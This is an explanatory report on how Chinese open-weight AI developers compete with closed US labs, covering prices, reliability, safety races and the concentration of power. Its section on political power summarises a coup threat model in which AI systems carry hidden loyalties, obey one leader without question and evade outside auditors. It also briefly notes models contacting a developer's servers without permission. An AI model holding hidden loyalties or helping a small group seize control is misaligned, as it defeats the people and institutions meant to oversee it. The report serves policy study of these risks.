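# Competition from Chinese AI developers: its effects on users, safety and the concentration of power

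## The Chinese and US developers and how they compete

Large language models are computer programs that write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. A small number of companies in the United States and China build the most capable ones. The leading US companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the models on private servers. Many of the leading Chinese companies also sell access, but they publish their models for anyone to download. The two groups have competed for the same users since January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model close enough to the best American ones that the stock market fell. This competition affects what people pay for AI, what answers they get, how much care developers take over safety and who controls the technology.

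### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, and all three keep their best models closed. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, attributes this to trade secrets, since a company that has spent heavily on training know-how and data has good reason not to share the result. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, notes that closed access has also made American companies far more successful in direct revenue.

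The Chinese field is wider than the fame of DeepSeek suggests. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that develop powerful models and release them openly. The main names on both sides, with release practices as Meinhardt and colleagues and the research organisation Epoch AI record them, are these:

| Developer | Background | Models | Usual way of release |
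|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Closed; the weaker gpt-oss models are open |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini | Closed; the weaker Gemma models are open |
| Meta | US | Llama, Muse | Llama open; Muse Spark (April 2026) closed |
| DeepSeek | Start-up from the hedge fund High-Flyer | V and R series | Open |
| Alibaba | Commerce and cloud group | Qwen | Mostly open; the largest "Max" models usually closed |
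| Moonshot AI | Start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent | Kimi | Open |
| Z.ai | Spin-off of Tsinghua University with some state investors | GLM | Open |

Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax also build large models, and more companies keep entering the field. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compared the entry of three big Chinese companies from other parts of the tech industry to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash each deciding to train a language model from scratch.

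### Open weights and closed access

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed models keep them and have customers send requests to the developer's servers. Customers do this through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. API customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word.

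"Open source" is a looser term, and people in both countries use it for models that are only open-weight. A fully open-source model would come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made it. Chinese releases rarely include that much, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, acknowledges that in AI the term mostly means open weights. The training data usually stay private, so a user can run and alter the model without knowing what data it was trained on.

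Licences also affect what others may do with a model. DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, while R1 a month later carried the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot's licence for its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is stricter. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

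A developer that keeps its model closed can still monitor use, ban accounts, repair faults or withdraw the model after release. It permanently gives up most of this control if it publishes the model's weights. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that a user can keep running an old copy after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it.

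### Three ways to use a Chinese model

The risks of using a Chinese AI model depend a good deal on whose computers run it, a distinction missing from much of the public debate.

Most ordinary users go to the developer's own app or paid service, so their prompts and files go to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. That company can read them, filter the answers and change the terms. It can also run short of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. DeepSeek capped conversation length and daily use for free personal users from 16 November 2026 and gave the freed computing power to paying customers, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

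A business in Ohio or Munich can avoid all of that by renting the same model from a US or European cloud company that has downloaded the weights. Epoch AI's table of tested models includes a Kimi K2.5 from Fireworks and a GLM-4.7 from Together, both US hosting companies. The prompts go to the host, so privacy depends on the host's security and on the law where it operates. If one host fails or raises its price, another can offer identical weights. But if training has made Kimi or Qwen avoid a political subject or write insecure code, the hosted copy will do the same unless the host retrains it. Among the safeguards against misuse, refusals that the developer trained into the model come with the weights, but filters, monitoring and account bans exist only if the host sets them up. Customers who use a model hosted outside China may also still depend on a Chinese company. Huawei sells DeepSeek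 models through its cloud in South Africa, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that such customers still depend on a foreign supplier.

Users have the most control when they run a model's weights on their own machines. No outside company needs to see their data, and none can cut off the model or replace it without telling them. But nobody monitors how they use the model, and a user with bad intentions can retrain it until it no longer refuses requests.

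Hardware limits who can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) puts the requirement at a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors, which is within reach of a company or university but not a household. Some Chinese model families also include versions of around a billion parameters that fit on a phone.

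Running a model locally does not settle every worry about data. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations might not know whether such models "phone home". A file of weights cannot send anything by itself, but the software around it can, as can an agent (a model with tools and permission to act) that has an internet connection. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Qwen models contacted Alibaba's servers without permission, and that follow-up research suggests this was accidental.

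### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

The reason most often given for publishing weights is a shortage of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have less money to spend on computing in any case. By Chan's figures, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion for 2026 alone. Developers need chips both to train a model and to answer requests. If Moonshot publishes a model's weights, hosting companies elsewhere can answer requests on chips that Moonshot could not have bought. "You basically unlock all that extra compute capacity," Chan told Scientific American. Moonshot still sells its own subscriptions and API access.

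Openness also brings a young company attention that it would struggle to buy. Researchers at the Chinese labs see it as a way to gain credibility abroad, Meinhardt and colleagues write, and outside developers improve the models they adopt. Luong counts more than 100,000 models that others have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese companies also give up less revenue than American companies would, because Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. The success of open models then leads other companies to release their own. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the loudest defenders of closed models in China, but Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

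DeepSeek built its name on open releases, and this has not put investors off. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) describes a funding round of at least $12 billion, backed by Tencent. Outsiders can't tell how much of that money was invested because of DeepSeek's openness rather than the quality of its models.

The Chinese government has encouraged open technology since at least its 2017 AI plan, and it now presents open models as a fairer alternative to American ones. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, contrasts them with an "oligopoly" of closed Western developers. This encouragement does not show that the government ordered companies to release open models. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and political recognition came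 only after its V3 model had drawn notice. Meinhardt and colleagues add that official favour could end quickly if an open model caused a serious incident.

Luong does not settle whether China's openness reflects preference or necessity. Alibaba's recent conduct points towards necessity, at least for the companies. Alibaba has its own cloud and designs its own chips, so it needs other people's computers less than Moonshot does. In August 2026 it promised for the first time to publish the weights of one of its top "Max" models. Three months later it released a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, by monthly subscription only and with no stated plan to publish its weights, as described in OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. DeepSeek is reportedly putting much of its new money into its own data centres. If chips become less scarce for the Chinese developers, one of their main reasons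 for openness will weaken.

### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1 on the 20th. Nvidia soon afterwards suffers the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history.
- **April to July 2025:** Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 follow, all with open weights.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss-120b.
- **April 2026:** DeepSeek releases V4.
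- **July 2026:** Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 on the 17th and publishes the weights on the 27th. Xinhua calls it the largest open-weight model to date.
- **November 2026:** Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 4th, twelve days after it began selling access. Tencent announces Hy4 the same day and promises the weights later. Baidu publishes an unfinished base version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash on the 5th. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max preview comes later in the month.

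*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too strong, since at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had reportedly built DeepSeek models into their systems by March 2025. But these models have become much more useful for practical work since R1.

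The best open-weight models still trail the best models overall. Epoch AI measured the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and calculated how recently the best model of any kind had been no better, within statistical error. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. Among models released in April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 and GPT-5.5 Pro about 159. The lag grows to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher.

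Open models may lag further than that, because they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. None of this evidence covers Kimi K3 or its successor, K3.1 Pro, whose standing depends on who measures it. Moonshot's own figures put K3.1 Pro within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, ranks K3.1 Pro first among open models and thirteenth overall.

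The Chinese developers' lag of months is small given the difference in resources. According to Luong's table for 2025, xAI trained Grok 4 with roughly 33 times as much computation as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. More efficient designs partly explain why the lag is small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at each step.

Another part is distillation, in which a developer sends a more capable model many questions and trains another model to reproduce the answers. DeepSeek openly used R1's outputs to improve smaller Qwen and Llama models. US developers accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their closed models through networks of disguised accounts, which Moonshot denies. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not by itself explain the Chinese labs' progress.

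### Four outcomes

People who disagree about Chinese competition are often talking about different effects, and it helps to separate four of them. The first is price and choice, meaning what users pay and how many good models they can pick from. The second is reliability and truthfulness, meaning whether a model stays available and whether its answers are accurate and free of political distortion. The third is safety, both from deliberate harm, such as cyberattacks, and from systems that go wrong because a developer was in a hurry. The fourth is the distribution of power. The fear is concentration of power, in which a few companies or one government decide who may use the most capable AI, at what price and for what purpose.

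A single release can affect users, safety and the concentration of power in different ways. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, users gained a strong model at a third of Claude Fable 5's API price, and businesses that downloaded it no longer had to worry about losing access. Anyone planning an attack could also keep a permanent copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised this objection on the day of the release, arguing that a developer cannot revoke access to weights once they are out. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, had just urged the US government not to restrict open models, arguing that a ban would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and open models create demand for Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips.

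The effect can be mixed even on a single outcome, such as the concentration of power. Kimi K3 makes its users less dependent on a few American companies, but Beijing may gain influence as more of the world builds on Chinese models. Closed access also has mixed effects, because the control that lets OpenAI or Anthropic shut out a criminal also lets them shut out a customer who has done nothing wrong.

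## The argument that foreign open models limit the power of a few companies

Chinese open models may limit the power of American companies by giving customers an alternative in a market that tends towards few sellers. A customer whom OpenAI or Anthropic shuts out is much better off if someone else offers a similar model. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but answering one more request with it costs very little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) attributes a strong tendency towards concentration to this cost structure. Scarce talent, data and computing power also make entry harder. At the extreme, the result is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. That company could also extend its power to the products that others build on its model, where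 competition would otherwise keep prices down.

### Exit, irrevocability, redundancy and inspection

Most of the argument rests on customers' ability to switch models. A company that runs its customer service on Claude must accept a price rise if it has no alternative. If it could move to Kimi K3 within a week, Anthropic would risk losing the account whenever it raised the price, changed the terms or refused some kind of work. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, calls this "a credible right to exit" and argues that open models can provide it without beating the best closed ones.

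Open models can hold down the leading developers' prices even if few customers switch to them. Economists call a market contestable if the threat of a rival is enough to keep prices down. According to daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a blog post by Martin Alderson, open models limit prices the way generic medicines do for branded ones. Alderson would pay ten times today's prices "without thinking twice", and he expects that an oligopoly with no open rivals would try to charge that much.

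A hospital that has downloaded Kimi K3 keeps a working copy whatever Moonshot later decides, although a new law could still forbid the hospital to use it. Closed models also give customers alternatives, as Gemini already does for users of Claude, but Google can withdraw Gemini.

Having several suppliers also protects users from a failure at any one of them. If most of an economy relies on three companies, one outage, break-in or government order can stop work in thousands of places at once. Having several suppliers only helps if they are independent of each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are separate companies, but all three are subject to orders from the US government, which in June 2026 issued one that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A Chinese or French developer is not subject to US orders in the same way, which is the main reason it might matter that an open model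 is foreign.

Outsiders who hold a model's weights can also test it as much as they like without asking the developer, study the calculations inside it and retrain it for their own purposes. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 analysed it instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

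Inspection is the weakest part of the argument, though, because developers are disclosing less about their training data. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) report in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that most downloaded open models came with some meaningful information about this data in 2022, but fewer than 40 percent did by 2025. Inspecting Kimi K3 also does not let anyone inspect Claude or GPT, whose owners open models are supposed to restrain.

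Some people object to the authority that closed models give their developers more than to the price. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a lab that controls access to the best models comes to believe its role is to govern the technology as well as build it. He accepts that many of the labs' leaders are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system".

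### Who argues for open models, and what they gain

The best-known statement of this argument is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Twenty-five companies signed it at first, and OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic has not signed.

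The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help start-ups and researchers obtain computing power. They defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

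Shepard (2026) observes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. The 270 signatories argue for open models as a source of American strength, so they have not endorsed the claim that Chinese models usefully limit American companies. They have asked for rules that would keep open models in general available, presumably including Chinese ones.

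Many of them would profit from such rules in ways beyond selling more chips and cloud computing. Artzi suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia is safer if no model developer grows strong enough to design its own chips. Microsoft earns better margins when it relies less on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* also points out that a divided market stops any one lab from threatening Microsoft's cloud and Windows businesses. OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

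Xi Jinping made a similar argument about countries. In his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he urged other governments to encourage open source and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is based in Shanghai. China stands to gain influence from this, and may also welcome the effect on American companies. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists geopolitical prestige and damage to American labs' revenue among five explanations for Chinese openness.

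### Anthropic's opposing case

Anthropic had set out the opposite view two months earlier in *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May that describes two possible futures. In the one the company wants, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. All the leading labs are American, and Chinese developers sell to few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing deploys them in its economy and army faster than democracies do, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap Chinese models across much of the developing world.

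Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited how much repression they can carry out. Capable AI could do much of that work. Chinese labs are under the jurisdiction of the Communist Party, so anything they build is available to the army and the security services. It also matters who gets a new capability first. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic also argues that a close race makes developers careless.

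In a post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American companies from using them. But he thinks openness has no bearing on his main fear, an authoritarian state with the strongest AI, because the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Instead of a ban, he would keep powerful chips out of China, punish large-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

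Anthropic's policy also serves its commercial interest. The company charges premium prices, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Cheap open models threaten those prices, and the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Limiting Chinese developers' computing power and distillation would weaken Anthropic's competitors whether or not it made anyone safer. However, Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models, which would have protected Anthropic's American business most directly.

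The motive does not make the argument wrong. A more serious problem is that Anthropic's preferred future is also highly concentrated, with a few labs in one country, presumably including Anthropic, far ahead of everyone else. The paper describes in detail how to keep Beijing from gaining that lead, but gives little attention to what would restrain the labs that hold it, apart from trusting elected governments to do so.

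### Whether a trailing model restrains the owner of the best one

An open model can limit the price of a better closed one, but only for work that both can do. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a company if the best closed model does it and $90 if an open model does it, and that running the open model costs $5. The open model leaves the company $85 better off, so the company will pay at most $15 for the closed one. That limit is the $5 cost of running the open model plus the $10 of extra value from the better result. If the open model cannot do the task, the company will pay up to $100 for the closed one.

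Customers doing routine work should therefore gain a good deal from an open model that is four months behind. Customers who need the newest capabilities gain much less, and the lag in cyber skills is longer than average. The lag also varies over time. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, open models were level with closed ones for nearly a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 moved ahead, according to the investor Tunguz. An open model has briefly led in one area. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 within a day on a widely watched ranking for coding websites and apps. Still, customers cannot use an open model to replace capabilities that a closed developer keeps to itself.

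A lag of months matters more if the worry is political power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines how a few people might use AI much more capable than today's to seize control of a state. It identifies three dangers: AI workers that obey one leader without question, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems for weapons development, strategy or cyberattack. The danger is greatest if one project is far more capable than its competitors, so a close rival should reduce it.

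A rival that trails too far behind may not limit the leading company's power. Outside auditors who rely on an open model would have weaker AI than the company, and so may fail to find a loyalty it has hidden in its own system. Davidson and colleagues also expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research. A four-month lag is short for a company that buys help with its code, but under those conditions the leader could gain a great deal in that time.

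The remedies Davidson and colleagues recommend include sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders and buying AI for critical government work from several independent providers. Publishing weights shares a system very broadly. But the US government is unlikely to choose a Chinese model as the backup for its military, so Kimi K3 would do little to diversify the government's suppliers.

Wider access to models that can attack computer systems makes it harder for one group to overpower everyone else, but it also makes it easier for many groups to do serious damage. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that once open models can carry out such attacks as well as Mythos does, a smaller group can disrupt important infrastructure at a moment that suits it. The benefits for competition are therefore not enough to decide whether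 a developer should publish a particular model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts wider competition and less centralised governance among the benefits of open models, but treats each release as a separate decision.

### Open weights and concentrated chips

The weights of Kimi K3 are of little use without a computer that can run them, and a few companies own most of the suitable computers. Several researchers conclude that open models do less to spread power than their supporters hope. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that where computing power is scarce, influence stays with a few actors even if the models are open. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier work that found many nominally open systems to be closed in substance.

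Running a model is different from training the next one. Many companies can rent out a server large enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The signatories of the July letter include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which own the largest clouds, and smaller hosts such as Fireworks, Together and Nebius. Customers can move the same weights between hosts, so open weights shift some bargaining power from model developers to cloud companies, which have to compete for customers.

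However, they all depend on chips, and the choice of chips is much narrower. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A business outside China that moves from GPT to Kimi is no longer subject to OpenAI's decisions, but it will probably still run Kimi on Nvidia's chips, and the US government decides which countries may buy those.

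Training is even more concentrated. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance more computing power. Open models could slow this cycle by taking away those payments, but they had not done so by late 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study by Longpre, Kaffee and colleagues, cites research that attributed 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue to closed models. Use has since shifted towards Chinese models on at least one marketplace, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many competing models. But if customers use open models only for cheap work, closed developers can keep most of the revenue that pays for their next models.

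Open models also become outdated. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available indefinitely, but after a year or two it would probably be a poor substitute for the best closed models. Open models will therefore keep limiting American companies' power only if developers release new ones, which requires funding. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight labs would have trouble raising money "as soon as later this year", according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. DeepSeek's funding round of at least $12 billion is evidence against that forecast, though smaller labs may find it harder to raise money.

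### A second centre of power, or many

A Chinese open model adds to the power of both the Chinese state and the people who download it. Beijing has no more control over a copy of Kimi K3 on a server in Munich than Moonshot does, but it has far more control over Moonshot, and so over what the company trains and publishes next.

That control may soon matter, because Chinese officials have discussed the security risks of powerful models with Alibaba and other companies, and one option was to restrict foreign access to the best models, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. The talks were at an early stage in July 2026. In the same weeks, the US government was pressing Anthropic and other American labs to limit foreign access. Having a second supplier protects a user only if the two are unlikely to fail at the same time, and both governments seem to be worried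 about the use of capable models in cyberattacks. If a future model alarms both governments, a company in Jakarta could lose access to new American and new Chinese models at about the same time.

China can gain influence from open models without restricting anything. Luong says that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which brings more adoption. Kaffee and Longpre expect the most widely used open models to shape which languages work well and whose cultural assumptions developers build in. China's influence would be greater if the models came with Chinese hardware. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that China is trying to tie its open models to chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies. A government that runs Qwen on its own machines, with staff who can maintain and retrain it, gains some independence from both the United States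 and China, but one that uses a Huawei data centre still depends on China.

None of this addresses Amodei's point about the Chinese army and security services. Published models are less worrying in that respect, because the Pentagon can download Kimi K3 as easily as the Chinese army can. But a lab that can train Kimi K3 can also train a powerful model and give it secretly to the Chinese state. No policy can remove that ability while preserving the labs' ability to offer American customers an alternative, and slowing the labs down reduces both.

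### Open models from outside China

The exit argument does not require the alternative to be Chinese. If Mistral in France or the American start-up Thinking Machines published a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro, customers could download it and switch to it in the same way. They would not have to worry about Chinese censorship, and the model would not help Beijing. So far, though, the strongest open model on Agent Arena is Moonshot's.

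OpenAI and Google publish open models that are weaker than GPT and Gemini because equally good ones would take sales from their closed products. A weaker model still helps customers with simple work, but it does little to limit the power of a company that designed it not to compete with its best product. Chinese labs have fewer sales of closed models in the West to protect. This is a more convincing reason to value them as a check than their nationality, and it would apply equally to a start-up in Paris or San Francisco that had no closed product.

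Relying on one American company for open models is also risky. Meta was long the main American source, but it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. Mistral has attached restrictive conditions to some of its licences, according to daily.dev's summary. Chinese companies can change course too, as Alibaba has with the preview of Qwen4-Max, and the number of these companies matters more than any one company's promises.

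Competition from China may also be one reason American open models exist. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, after DeepSeek's success. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company was "on the wrong side of history" over open source, according to TipRanks' *This Is How OpenAI Will Benefit from Its New Open-Weight AI Models*. One release is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have had other motives. But several American advocates now present open models mainly as a way to compete with China. The venture capital firm a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* makes this argument, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules against open weights would leave the field to other countries. Without Chinese models to compete with, this reason for publishing American ones would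 no longer apply.

An American open model also offers less independence to people outside the United States. They could keep any version they had already downloaded, but the US government could block the next one. European models would help most here. Kaffee and Longpre find that Europe accounts for a smaller share of open-model downloads than the United States or China, but that a much larger part of Europe's share comes from universities, nonprofits and scattered research groups. Such groups are hard for one government or company to control, but they also have the least money for training a frontier model.

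### What evidence would support each side

If open models do restrain American companies, large customers should move work to them when a closed supplier raises prices or cuts off access, and suppliers should sometimes back down to keep those customers. It would not be enough for customers to use open models for cheap tasks while paying whatever OpenAI or Anthropic asks for the rest. Open models would also have to stay close behind even the systems that closed developers keep for internal use. Moonshot and Alibaba would have to keep releasing new weights after they had enough chips to serve their own customers. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max will be an early test.

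Evidence for Anthropic's view is harder to obtain because armies and security services do not publish it. It would include Chinese agencies using near-frontier domestic models for surveillance or attacks that older models could not support. It would also include Beijing keeping its best models for the state, or demanding political concessions from countries that rely on Chinese models and data centres. But Anthropic's conclusion also requires evidence that American labs with a lead of a year or two, and the government that regulates them, would accept outside limits on how they use that lead. If they instead dictated terms to customers and allies who had no alternative, preventing China from concentrating power would have concentrated it in the United States.

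## What models of a technology race predict about safety

The idea that a close race makes developers careless predates Anthropic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first transformative AI and able to finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Economists and political scientists have since extended the model to cover luck, rival states and companies that can watch each other. These models help show when Chinese competition would make AI more dangerous and when it would make little difference, but they are not evidence of how OpenAI or Moonshot actually behaves.

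### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team in the model has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

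Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will accept second place if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

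The leader's best level of care is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. If it took more care, it would lose the race to a less careful rival, and taking less would add risk unnecessarily, because it would win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. The leader can keep its safety as high as 0.8 and still win, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.4, but it would gain no more from that than from letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). If the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the leader stays at 0.8, the follower can win with safety of almost 0.6, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it gets from letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60 percent. A leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can take every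 precaution. If the teams are level, both drop every precaution and disaster is certain. That extreme result is a good reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts.

The model measures a lead relative to the extra progress a team could make by abandoning all its precautions. If full precautions would delay a lab by ten months, a four-month lead counts as 0.4 and a ten-month lead as 1.

### More competitors and more information

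Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities vary. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk falls as µ rises. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
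| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table. With five, the best two are usually closer in capability, and a team that will probably lose anyway gives up less by taking risks. The pattern reverses when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 6, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team hardly ever beats four others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also find that when an industry with fixed resources splits into more firms, more of those resources go into speed.

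A new Chinese lab does not necessarily add to the danger. If capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams matters in the basic model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete closely, so a Chinese lab that trails all three would change nothing in that model. It could matter if enmity differs between pairs of rivals, a refinement that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not work out. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind the leader with enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.9. The leader could keep safety of 0.5 against the American rival but only 0.33 against the Chinese one, so the more distant competitor would determine how much care the leader takes.

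The table only partly supports Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that teams become more dangerous as they learn more about each other. Complete ignorance is the safest case, but teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, except at e = 1 and µ = 2. There, two teams face a risk of 42 percent if they know everyone's capability and 33 percent if they know only their own.

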